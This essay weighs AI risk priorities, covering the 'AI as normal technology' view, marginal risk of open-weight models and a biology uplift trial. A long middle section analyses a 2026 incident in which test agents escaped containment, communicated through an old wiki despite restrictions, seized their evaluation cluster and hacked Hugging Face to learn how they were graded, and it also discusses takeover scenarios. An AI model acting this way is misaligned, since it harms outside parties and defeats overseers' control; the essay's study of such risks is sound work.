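Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a speculative risk is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor don't count nuclear war as a speculative risk, because an analyst who puts its chance in the next decade at 10% is mostly expressing uncertainty about events that haven't happened yet, which more observation is unlikely to remove. They do count the scenario in which a machine turns the whole world into paperclips as speculative,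 because it depends on assumptions about AI that research might show to be false.

A speculative risk can still be important under this definition. Astronomers responded to the 2% by taking more measurements, and an example with invented figures shows why that can be sensible. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a danger is real, that it would do 1,000 units of harm if it were, and that complete protection costs 200 units. Doing nothing leads to 100 units of harm on average, so it is better than buying protection now. But research that reliably settled the question would let people buy protection only if they needed it, at an average cost of 20 units. The research is therefore worth up to 80 units, even though protection isn't yet worth buying.

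Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the 10%. They think probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis, because there is no record of similar events and no precise model, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. The figure matters, because the research in the example is worth only 8 units if the chance is 1%, and less than one if it is 0.1%. But the same objection applies to very low estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in its own right, by funding research on risks, monitoring how AI is used and how it fails, and encouraging researchers who disagree to run studies together.

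The comparison with the asteroid has a weakness, though. YR4's path didn't depend on anyone's decisions while astronomers were measuring it, whereas the risk of an AI catastrophe depends partly on how companies will train future systems and how much access people will give them. These decisions are as hard to predict as those that lead to war, and research on today's models can't settle what people will build in 2030.

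Some misuse is speculative in the same sense. Nobody knows for certain whether a chatbot can help a beginner build a working biological weapon, and experiments could help settle the question. Bioterrorism is dangerous without AI, but AI might add close to nothing to that danger. A strategist who put every speculative risk last would also have to give lower priority to some of the risks used to justify misuse work.

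### Agents that exceeded their authority in 2026

The best evidence so far on all four claims comes from an incident in the summer of 2026. OpenAI was running a hacking test on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. It had reduced the models' usual refusals for the test and meant to keep them off the internet, but the agents got online and broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and counted about 1,200 agents communicating with one another, about 700 of which joined the attack. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan say that the agents attacked the company to find out how the test was grading them.

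*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) dates the first escapes within OpenAI to May and the first large waves of online activity to June. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous system of AI agents. A few days later, OpenAI acknowledged that the agents ran on its models (Hendrix, 2026, *Despots, DSA Fines, and an 'Autonomous' AI Attack*).

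Accounts of the attack's sophistication differ. Alexander puts it at the level of a nation state. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI Hugging Face hack*, reports that the agents reached four accounts and that researchers considered the attack noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable. The limited damage from this attack is reassuring, but it doesn't show how much agents with a more harmful aim could have done. According to the introduction to Christiano's lectures, the agents also took over the computer cluster running their own evaluation.

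Other cases soon came to light. Kapoor and Narayanan describe OpenAI agents that used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions, and others that attacked a public software repository. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs during cyber testing. The rate may be much lower in ordinary office work, because agents in cyber tests are given hacking tasks. Still, the cases show that the problem isn't confined to one company.

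### Three explanations and what they predict

Alexander regards the Hugging Face attack as a textbook case of misaligned goals. Early language models learned to predict text, so they mostly imitated people, and many observers decided that the old fear of single-minded machines no longer applied. Companies then trained models to complete tasks such as coding and hacking. Alexander thinks this second stage of training gives models the goals of succeeding at the current task, repeating whatever earned rewards before, and gaining capabilities that make them more successful in general.

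As an odd example of a model repeating rewarded behaviour, he cites GPT-5.1, which silently used a calculator to add one and one on about 5% of unrelated queries, apparently because its training had reinforced calculator use. In the Hugging Face case, he accepts some mitigating factors, including the nature of the test, the reduced safeguards and possibly a badly built test environment. But he rejects the defence that the agents were only following OpenAI's instructions, because the paperclip machine in the thought experiment also does what people tell it.

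The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes its title from Charles Perrow's term for failures that complex technologies produce even under flawless management. Its main precedent is the Morris worm of 1988, a student's experiment that got out of control and infected about a tenth of the machines on the internet. It led to the first computer emergency response team, at Carnegie Mellon University, although a wider network of teams that trusted one another took until about 2005 to build. On this account, an accident whose causes people can study is a warning of deliberate attacks to come that does relatively little harm. Perrow himself, however, concluded that society might need to redesign or abandon some technologies. In *Downwind of the Labs* (2026), the security analyst Rich Mogull similarly compares the agents' escapes to industrial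 accidents that spread into the surrounding community.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who now works at the AI Now Institute, blames the incident on missing safeguards and says very basic engineering practices could have "perfectly prevented" it. In her view, talk of autonomy and intent benefits OpenAI because it excuses the company while making its products look powerful. Hendrix reports that many observers also thought OpenAI was trying to shift the blame to its models.

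None of the three offers a precise forecast, but each explanation implies something about what should happen next:

| Explanation | Main cause | What to expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astral Codex Ten: misaligned goals | Training that rewards success at tasks | More capable agents break rules on more kinds of task and hide it better | Agents attempt fewer forbidden shortcuts as they improve |
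| Foundation for American Innovation: normal accident | Complex systems that fail even under good management | Accidents at careful companies too, followed by deliberate attacks with swarms of agents | Careful companies use agents widely for years without a serious accident |
| AI Now Institute: missing safeguards | A company that neglected basic engineering | Escapes stop wherever companies apply known safeguards | Agents keep escaping from companies that have applied them |

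Alexander mainly explains why the agents tried to cheat, while Khlaaf mainly explains why they were able to get out. Both could be right. If companies built better barriers and agents kept trying to get past them, there would be fewer escapes, as Khlaaf expects, but the tendency that worries Alexander would remain. Testing both explanations therefore requires counting attempts as well as escapes, over many runs, because most runs may contain no attempt.

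Khlaaf's denial of autonomy is harder to accept. Helen Toner writes in Fortune (2026) that the agents took thousands of autonomous actions over several days to expand their access. That is autonomy in the ordinary engineering sense. The dispute over intent is partly about language. In *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, Marcus (2026) joins the neuroscientist Anil Seth in criticising a popular description of the agents as a series of secret "civilizations". Seth still accepts that the agents did unexpectedly bad things and that companies need much better test environments.

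The Hugging Face agents kept choosing actions that led towards some result, even when people had put barriers in their way. A strategist needs to know whether a system behaves like this, but she doesn't need to decide whether the agents had intentions like a person's.

Christiano goes further than Alexander. He thinks the hack unfolded almost as an attempted AI takeover would, except that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. He believes a swarm of agents might try to overthrow a government as early as next year, and might succeed. But those two missing elements account for most of the difference between cheating on a test and seizing a country. Christiano expects faster progress as AI automates AI research, which could explain how agents would become more capable so soon, but doesn't by itself explain why they would acquire the ambition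 to take over.

### How Narayanan and Kapoor changed their view

In their September essay on the incidents, Kapoor and Narayanan agree with security practitioners that OpenAI didn't take adequate precautions, and say that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. But they also agree with AI safety researchers that preventing future incidents isn't a solved problem. They say more capable agents will require new research on control, tools that companies can easily use, and organisational changes to make sure companies use them. They also want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do.

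They admit several mistakes in their original essay. They paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company develops and evaluates a model, before it is widely deployed. They were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are, and so underestimated how quickly AI could improve at particular skills such as hacking.

The admission about precautions most weakens the argument from earned trust, which depends on what organisations do by default. If a leading AI company neglected basic precautions while testing its models' ability to hack, a strategist can't assume that an ordinary firm will make an agent prove itself before giving it access. Kapoor and Narayanan also now say that cyberattacks have unique properties that let agents carry them out autonomously. Their distinction between capability and power was already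 weakest in this area.

They still reject the idea that an agent acting outside human control is inherently catastrophic. They want people to identify specific risks, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and defend against each. They also think the next investment will probably do more good in control, which limits what an agent can do, than in alignment. The incidents support this for now, because companies weren't using known control techniques. Once they do, the easiest improvements will have been made, and control may no longer be the better investment.

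Kapoor and Narayanan also claim some support for their belief in early warnings. They note that the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces. But an agent that hid its traces well wouldn't be among the known cases, so those cases may make agents look worse at hiding than they are.

Toner points out that the public learned of the attack only because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. No policy then in force for managing the risks of advanced models would have required the companies to tell even the government. She calls AI companies' internal use of unreleased models an enormous blind spot. Alexander asks how many similar incidents have stayed secret.

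In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor call warnings of human extinction sincere but wrong. They are more open to Dario Amodei's suggestion that swarms of agents might take over the entire internet. They consider his wording somewhat hyperbolic, but say the idea is "not obviously outside the realm of possibility" and deserves study. Five years earlier, Narayanan had taught his Princeton students that cascading failures could bring down essentially the whole internet for an extended period. He and Kapoor complain that security experts do not routinely model such disasters.

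Together with what they accept about the summer's incidents, this suggests a route to catastrophe that doesn't require superintelligence or a paperclip maximizer. Agents would exceed their authority in an area where they can act autonomously and damage a network that may be able to fail all at once. Each step is uncertain, and an accident at one company may never become a disaster. But this route starts from things agents have already done, so it is less speculative than the one Narayanan and Kapoor dismissed in 2025.

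### What the incidents do to the four claims

The evidence has gone most strongly against the claim that AI systems won't act on their own for long. Hundreds of agents worked for days on an attack that nobody had ordered. Most agents may still soon get stuck on most tasks, but a strategist can no longer assume this about hacking tasks.

Whether the agents pursued aims beyond their task depends on how broadly one defines the task. They attacked a company that had no part in the test, which went far beyond anything OpenAI had authorised. But they did it to learn about their grading, so the attack doesn't show that they had lasting aims of their own. Alexander cites Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that merely misbehaves and a true "rogue AI", which has escaped its servers and acts to evade human control. He places the Hugging Face agents in the first group.

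The incidents weaken the claim that people can keep AI from gaining catastrophic power, but they don't refute it. The agents gained access that nobody had given them, both inside OpenAI and outside it, so companies can't assume that a system has only the power they chose to grant. They need active security to keep it from gaining more. However, reaching four accounts gives an AI far less power than controlling a power grid or an army would, and Narayanan and Kapoor know of no harm to ordinary people from the attack.

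People did catch the agents, but slowly. If the escapes began in May, as Yudkowsky and colleagues say, about two months passed before the public heard about any of them, and it was the victim who announced it. That was soon enough only because the agents had done so little harm. The claim that people will catch dangerous systems in time needs better evidence, such as companies repeatedly stopping agents before they reach anyone else's computers.

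### Why this belief affects the ranking most directly

Gradual progress and adaptable institutions can reduce the danger from both misuse and misalignment, and slow diffusion gives little reason to change an estimate of either. Doubt about autonomous AI, however, lowers the estimate for misalignment and leaves the one for misuse almost unchanged, because people could still order agents to attack even if the agents would never do so without orders.

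The computer scientist and entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan told Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, that biological warfare is a real existential risk, while extinction caused by AI is a "made-up" one that is prominent because of science fiction. If Kaplan came to believe that AI agents could do catastrophic harm on their own, he would lose his main reason for ranking the two risks so far apart.

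The events of 2026 also make misuse look more dangerous, so they don't simply reverse his ranking. The Foundation for American Innovation quotes Dean Ball, a vice president at OpenAI, who expects malicious people to deploy swarms of agents on purpose and give them advantages that the agents in OpenAI's test lacked. Such an attack wouldn't need a misaligned agent. The incidents are therefore a reason to worry more about both risks, but they don't show which worry should increase more.

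They do make it harder to leave misalignment out of the next budget. Kapoor and Narayanan, who doubt that misaligned AI will cause a catastrophe, now call for investment in controlling agents inside AI companies. These controls would mainly prevent agents from exceeding their authority, although some could also stop an intruder who tried to use a company's agents for an attack. None would stop an attacker who ran a downloaded model on their own computers.

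## Marginal risk and open-weight models

Nobody can take back a model's weights, so publishing them is the last decision a developer fully controls. The belief in marginal risk is about how to judge that decision, and it comes down to a subtraction:

marginal risk = (risk with the open model) − (risk without it)

Suppose fraudsters would steal $100 million next year without a certain model and $104 million with it. The model's marginal risk is the difference, $4 million, even if they use it in half of their frauds, because they would have committed most of those frauds without it. The $100 million figure is the hard one to estimate. Nobody can observe what would happen without the model, so an analyst has to judge what attackers would have used instead.

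### Six steps, applied to biology

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this subtraction into a procedure, which they based on the way computer security experts analyse threats. It has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
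3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against whatever they add.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

In biology, one threat is a beginner who wants to make a known virus from its published genetic sequence, using a downloaded model that no longer refuses dangerous requests. Another is a state laboratory, which already employs experts and might want help with something new.

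A beginner can get accurate information about viruses that cause pandemics from a language model, but he can also find it in published papers on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 which found that access to a model didn't significantly improve on web search for this purpose. Existing defences also stand in his way, including controls on dangerous materials and, at some suppliers, screening of DNA orders. The difficulty of laboratory work protects people too, although nobody designed it as a defence.

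Showing added risk requires comparing similar people with and without the model. Early research often omitted this comparison. Kapoor and colleagues scored seven studies of misuse against their six steps and judged six of the studies incomplete. A 2023 study of biological risk lacked four steps, including any evidence that open models increased the existing risk, though its warning could still be correct.

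New defences against the beginner would mostly be downstream, such as better DNA screening. Finally, the analyst has to state their assumptions, for example that hands-on skill is the main obstacle. If a later model could explain from a photograph why cells were dying, that assumption might no longer hold and the analyst would have to redo the analysis.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the procedure to two cases and reached different conclusions. They judged the marginal risk low in automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had long had other tools and defenders could use the models too. They judged it considerable in fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had existed for decades, but people could adapt open image models to depict a particular person, amateurs could then use the adapted versions, and some ran on a phone.

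In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open models to find software flaws automatically. By October 2026, as Epoch AI reported, an open model had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks. Kapoor and colleagues had said that marginal risk would change as models and defences changed, so the newer result is a reason to repeat their analysis often rather than to abandon it. But a government that had written the 2024 assessment into a lasting rule would now be relying on an outdated estimate.

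### What beginners could do in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, provided the missing comparison for biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions.

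For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and had to choose the materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

The main test was whether participants completed the three core tasks of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) did so, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference of one person is not evidence that AI either hindered or helped them.

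Too few people succeeded for the planned analysis to be informative, so Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made a person 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval ranges from AI reducing the chance of success by about a quarter to more than doubling it. Under the model, the probability that AI helped at all was 85.5%. The estimate is best treated as rough, since they ran this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded.

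The trial therefore neither shows uplift nor excludes it. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. With the completion rates they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success.

The AI group made more partial progress, getting further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In that group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches a beginner more than reading a description.

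Computer-based tests suggest a much larger effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Taken alone, that result suggests that AI would help greatly in a laboratory, while the trial's completion rates suggest that it would not help at all. The trial deserves more weight because laboratory work is closer to what an attacker would have to do, but it was too small to settle how much AI helps.

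The study also tested models that are now old. Participants began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and received GPT-5 only partway through. *BioTIER* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4.8, on evidence that it could plausibly help people with basic technical training to pursue known biological weapons. That is a company's cautious judgement, not a measured effect on people, but it still makes the 2025 figures a poor guide to the most capable models of 2026. Hong and colleagues also warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

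The trial is also an incomplete measure of marginal risk for two reasons. It compared AI with no AI, so it can't show how much risk one more open release would add when other models are already available. It also fixed the number of people who tried, because the researchers recruited and paid them. The risk from beginners depends on how many attempt an attack as well as on each one's chance of success, and AI might also encourage people to try who otherwise wouldn't.

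### OpenAI's test of a single release

Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions. The first, about absolute risk, is whether attackers could retrain the model to the level OpenAI calls High, at which it could give beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The second, about marginal risk, is whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

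*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI retrained an open-weight model as an attacker might. The researchers imagined a skilled group that couldn't build such a model but could spend millions of dollars retraining one. They first rewarded the model for answering dangerous requests, until it refused almost none. Then they trained it to browse the web and solve biology problems, including finding errors they had planted in laboratory protocols. They trained a separate version on hacking challenges.

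The biology version scored below o3 on all but one internal test, and OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High. In hacking, retraining barely helped, and no version of the model could get through any of the simulated networks without hints. OpenAI concluded that the model didn't reach High in either area.

To answer the second question, Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained model with the leading open models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The retrained model was generally the most capable in biology, but by small margins. On tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about three to five points above DeepSeek R1. They concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability.

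The comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss adds, because OpenAI didn't retrain the rival models in the same way, and an attacker could have improved DeepSeek R1 too. On the other hand, OpenAI may not have found the worst that gpt-oss could do, since a determined group might collect better data or build better tools around the model. The study also measured answers to test questions, not what a person could do in a laboratory with the model's help, and OpenAI was judging its own release. Even so, the study is much better than testing whether an unmodified model refuses bad requests.

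### Assessments and policy in 2026

Later developers have made the same kind of comparison with stronger rivals. The American company Reflection published its first open-weight model, Beam, in November 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam with the open models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and rates its effect as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, hacking and loss of control. Reflection also reports that Beam refuses or deflects 88.9% of harmful requests, but this figure is little help in estimating the worst case, because OpenAI easily removed the refusals from gpt-oss.

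The models that developers used for comparison changed completely in fifteen months. A model far more capable than gpt-oss could receive much the same marginal-risk assessment in 2026 as gpt-oss did in 2025, because the models it was compared with had also improved.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most evaluations still don't compare open models with existing tools and closed models. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, produced the framework jointly with Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3. The framework would base the strictness of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. A release that exceeds them would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them would need only simple checks.

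American policy began with the same idea. In 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to report on the benefits and risks of open models. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the report in July 2024. It assessed open models by their marginal risk, found too little evidence at the time to justify restricting them, and advised the government to keep monitoring them.

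That report is old and dealt with much weaker models, but the government still doesn't restrict open releases. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026) that the White House planned to exempt open models even from its voluntary review. Hedlin complains in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026) that policymakers have paid surprisingly little attention to what the government should do about open models, although most of the capable ones are Chinese.

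Proposals from outside government mostly favour more openness. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that the greater danger at present is the harm government restrictions would do to innovation and liberty. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes letting AI companies cooperate on security without breaking antitrust law if they publish open models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation.

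If an equally capable Chinese model can be downloaded for free, withholding an American open model would prevent little harm, so marginal reasoning supports leaving it unrestricted. But a Chinese developer can make the same argument about its American rivals. The danger could keep growing even though each developer would be right about its own release.

### Which world to compare with

Suppose each new open model adds 3% to the risk that the previous one left behind. Whoever evaluates a release against the models already available will find an increase of 3% every time. After ten releases, though, the risk is 1.03 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 1.34 times what it was at the start:

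| Release | Increase over the previous release | Total increase since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3% | 3% |
| 5th | 3% | 16% |
| 10th | 3% | 34% |
| 24th | 3% | 103% |

If each release added 3% to the risk, a government that stopped only releases adding more than 5% would stop none of them, and the risk would have doubled by the twenty-fourth. The 3% is invented, and real releases would differ from one another, but the problem doesn't depend on the exact figure. In their study of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could raise open models to dangerous levels without any clear jump. Under the Manhattan Institute's proposal, the result would depend heavily on whether the independent evaluators compared each scheduled release with the last one or with a fixed starting point.

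The marginal risks of individual models can add up to far less than the risk from all of them together. Suppose two companies publish equally dangerous models on the same day, and attackers need only one of them. Removing either model alone would leave the risk unchanged, so each has a marginal risk of zero, even though removing both would eliminate all the risk they created.

Analysts can choose among several baselines, and each answers a different question:

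| Compared with | What the comparison measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | How much AI as a whole has changed the danger | It can blame one release for help that attackers could already get from another model |
| Today's open models | What this release adds to what anyone can already download | It misses an increase spread over many releases |
| Today's closed models | What attackers gain from having the weights instead of using a company's service | It can pass every open model that trails the closed ones, however dangerous both become |

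The trial by Hong and colleagues used the first baseline, and OpenAI used the other two for gpt-oss. Their results don't conflict, because they measured different things.

A comparison with closed models also depends on how well their safeguards work. Suppose attackers could do 100 units of harm with a closed model without safeguards, and its safeguards prevent 80 of those units. An equally capable open model adds no harm compared with the closed model without safeguards, but it adds 80 units compared with the safeguarded model that attackers actually face.

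For biology, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests. They treated this version as an upper estimate of what an attacker could get out of o3 by tricking it or splitting a dangerous request into harmless parts. This made the release look safer than a comparison with the guarded o3 would have. Kapoor and colleagues warn against the opposite error of assuming that closed models are safe, since people have repeatedly got round their safeguards. The right baseline lies somewhere between the guarded and unguarded o3, and finding it would require testing how often real attackers succeed.

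### How defenders of marginal risk reply

Defenders can answer that when a developer decides whether to publish a model in November 2026, no one can recall the earlier ones. If attackers already have something almost as good, refusing to publish gives up the model's benefits and prevents little harm. This is a good argument about a single release. But a government usually chooses a rule that will apply to many future releases, so it should compare a world in which the whole series comes out with one in which it comes out later or not at all.

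An evaluator can report both how much risk a model adds beyond the last release and how much open models have added since some fixed date. Tse and colleagues recommend something close to this. They accept that small increases can compound, and want developers to review periodically whether the trend has changed what they should release. They also want developers to weigh the danger from a model against society's ability to withstand it, so whether a release is acceptable in a country could depend on whether that country has strengthened its defences. Wallace and colleagues similarly recommend considering absolute as well as marginal risk.

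Neither group gives a formula for the total. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a related gap: AI developers have no established way to combine separate risks into one decision about whether a model is safe enough. Someone also has to assess the cumulative risk. If five companies each publish two of the ten models in the example, each has added about 6%, and none is responsible for the full 34%. A public body could track the total, but a developer reviewing only its own releases could not.

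A second reply is that open models also help defenders. Tse and colleagues point out that defenders can adapt an open model and run it on their own computers instead of depending on a few closed providers. Suppose each release adds 3% to the risk through attackers and then removes 2% through better defence. Ten releases would raise the risk by about 10%, compared with 34% if defence didn't improve. If better defence removed 4% each time, ten releases would lower the risk by about 11%. A small difference in how much defenders gain can therefore determine whether a series of releases makes people safer.

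Evaluators should apply the same test to these benefits as to the risks. If defenders already have good models, another one may add as little for them as it does for attackers. The benefits also come sooner in some fields than in others. A software company can use a new model to find its own flaws within days, but a vaccine maker still has to run trials. Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework is incomplete as a guide to releases because it doesn't show how to weigh marginal benefits against marginal risks. It also can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of, so even a careful evaluator may approve a model that later proves dangerous.

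### Why the test often shrinks AI misuse

Kapoor and colleagues designed their framework to test claims about misuse, and applying it often leads to more modest claims. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to bioterrorism. They accept that the danger is real and that terrorists will probably find some use for language models. But they consider bioterrorism no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because information about biological weapons is already widely available online. They add that existing defences, such as restricting access to dangerous materials and equipment, will also work against terrorists who use AI.

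This argument changes what a funder should pay for, though the total danger of bioterrorism stays the same. Measures that act only on AI could remove at most the danger that AI adds, while better DNA screening could also reduce the danger that has nothing to do with AI.

An example shows how much depends on the size of the uplift. Suppose bioterrorism would cause 100 units of expected harm without AI, and that better screening would halve whatever the total turned out to be. The 1.42 and 2.62 below come from the pooled estimate in Hong and colleagues' trial. They describe single laboratory tasks and not whole attacks, so they serve only as illustrations:

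| Uplift from AI | Total harm with AI | Harm that screening prevents | Most that AI restrictions could prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.42 times | 142 | 71 | 42 |
| 2 times | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 2.62 times | 262 | 131 | 162 |

At the central estimate, screening prevents more harm than even a perfect restriction on AI would, and no real restriction would be perfect. Restrictions could prevent more only if AI more than doubled the danger. The trial doesn't rule that out, and the models of 2026 may provide more uplift than those of 2025. But on present evidence, a funder who accepts marginal reasoning and worries about bioterrorism has a better case for spending on biosecurity than on AI policy. She could still call herself misuse-first, although much of her money would go to measures that would be worth having even without language models.

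The kinds of defence that work against attackers without AI may also be the right ones against attackers with it, but people will need more of them if AI greatly increases the number of attempts. A supplier that catches 99 of every 100 dangerous orders misses one if there are 100 and ten if there are 1,000.

Judging misuse by marginal risk lowers the priority of some kinds, but fake sexual images stay near the top. A strategist who applied this reasoning consistently would separate the kinds of misuse that AI has made much worse from those it has barely changed, instead of treating misuse as one risk.

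Subtracting the risk that exists without AI lowers estimates of misuse risk but not of misalignment risk. Terrorists, fraudsters and hackers were causing harm long before language models, so the subtraction removes a large part of the danger from them. No AI system could have seized power before AI existed, so there is nothing to subtract from that danger, whatever its size. Kapoor and colleagues left takeover scenarios out of their framework as speculative. Tse and colleagues left out loss of control because they saw no substantial evidence that publishing a model's weights increases that risk compared with releasing the same model in closed form. Both choices are reasonable in a guide to open releases, but a strategist comparing misuse with misalignment can't rely on a method that researchers have applied almost entirely to misuse.

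## Whether a misuse-first priority follows from the five beliefs

Marginal reasoning makes some kinds of misuse look less urgent, while doubt about autonomous AI makes misalignment look less urgent. A strategist who holds all five beliefs therefore has to combine reasons that pull in different directions. The argument for a misuse-first strategy would run like this:

1. AI spreads through the economy and society over decades.
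2. AI's capabilities grow gradually.
3. Institutions can adapt to AI with tools they already have.
4. Catastrophe caused by an AI system pursuing goals against human intent is a speculative danger.
5. The danger of an open-weight model is the risk it adds to what already exists.

Therefore the next unit of effort should go to preventing misuse.

The conclusion doesn't follow. It is a claim about where effort would do the most good, and none of the premises mentions what effort would accomplish. Anyone who wants to reach it has to add at least three more:

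6. Much of the harm from misuse will remain after institutions have adapted.
7. More effort against misuse will prevent a good part of that harm.
8. Systemic harm is a lower priority than misuse.

The claim that much harm will remain is in tension with the belief in adaptable institutions, because institutions that adapt well leave less harm to prevent. To hold both, a person must think institutions will adapt only partly, or only when someone pays them to.

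Whether more effort against misuse works depends on the kind of effort. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor say that training models to refuse misuse has proved extremely brittle and probably can't be fixed. A funder who agreed with them that misuse is a real danger could still waste money on this training.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the claim that systemic harm is a lower priority, at least as a judgement about which harms matter most.

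### Why Narayanan and Kapoor rank systemic risks higher

The systemic risks listed in the essay include entrenched discrimination, massive job losses in particular occupations, worse working conditions, the decline of the free press and democratic backsliding. Narayanan and Kapoor write that if AI is normal technology, these risks become "far more important" than the catastrophic ones, in which they include misuse. They reason that systemic harm arises when people and organisations use AI to advance their own interests and so amplify society's existing instabilities, which can happen without a terrorist or a disobedient AI. Their precedent is the Industrial Revolution, which drew workers into cities where they faced harsh conditions and exploitation, and gave rise to both industrial capitalism and socialism.

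Narayanan and Kapoor compare their view with the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive catastrophes, in which an uncontrollable AI system openly takes over, and accumulative ones, in which many smaller harms caused by AI gradually weaken society. They want to shift attention in roughly the same direction as Kasirzadeh, from decisive risks to accumulative ones. But they note that Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario still depends largely on cyberattackers and other hostile people, whereas they are worried about "the current path of capitalism". They also think systemic harms are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. A funder who cares only about extinction could therefore accept their whole account of AI and still not put systemic risks first.

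In another passage of the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say they worry less about superintelligence than about people using AI for their own ends. Their examples include terrorism and cyberwarfare, but also business practices that widen inequality, which they call the most common case. The passage supports putting human conduct ahead of misaligned machines, but it doesn't put criminals ahead of companies, so it isn't misuse-first, though a quick reader could think it is.

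The Industrial Revolution is good evidence that an ordinary technology can cause enormous social harm, but weaker evidence for the ranking, because it doesn't show how that harm compares with what terrorists might do with AI. Even if systemic harm is greater, it may be harder to reduce. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest strengthening social safety nets and taxing AI companies to pay for journalism and the arts. A million dollars would hardly affect a national safety net. But they also suggest requiring AI companies to negotiate with publishers under a regulator's supervision, and a campaign for such a law might achieve a lot for its cost.

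### Combining harm and effort

A strategist can keep the size of a risk apart from the effect of working on it by multiplying two quantities:

priority = expected harm × share of that harm removed by one more unit of effort

Expected harm is harm weighted by its likelihood, and a unit of effort might be a million dollars. The figures in this example are invented. Misuse and misalignment each start with 20 units of expected harm, and one more unit of effort would remove 3% of either. Systemic risk starts with 40 units, but the same effort would remove only 1% of it. Each row adds one belief to those above it.

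| Belief added | Misuse | Misalignment | Systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 × 3% = 0.60 | 20 × 3% = 0.60 | 40 × 1% = 0.40 |
| Doubt about autonomous AI | 0.60 | 2 × 3% = 0.06 | 0.40 |
| Slow diffusion | 0.60 | 0.06 | 30 × 1% = 0.30 |
| Gradual capability growth | 16 × 3% = 0.48 | 1 × 3% = 0.03 | 0.30 |
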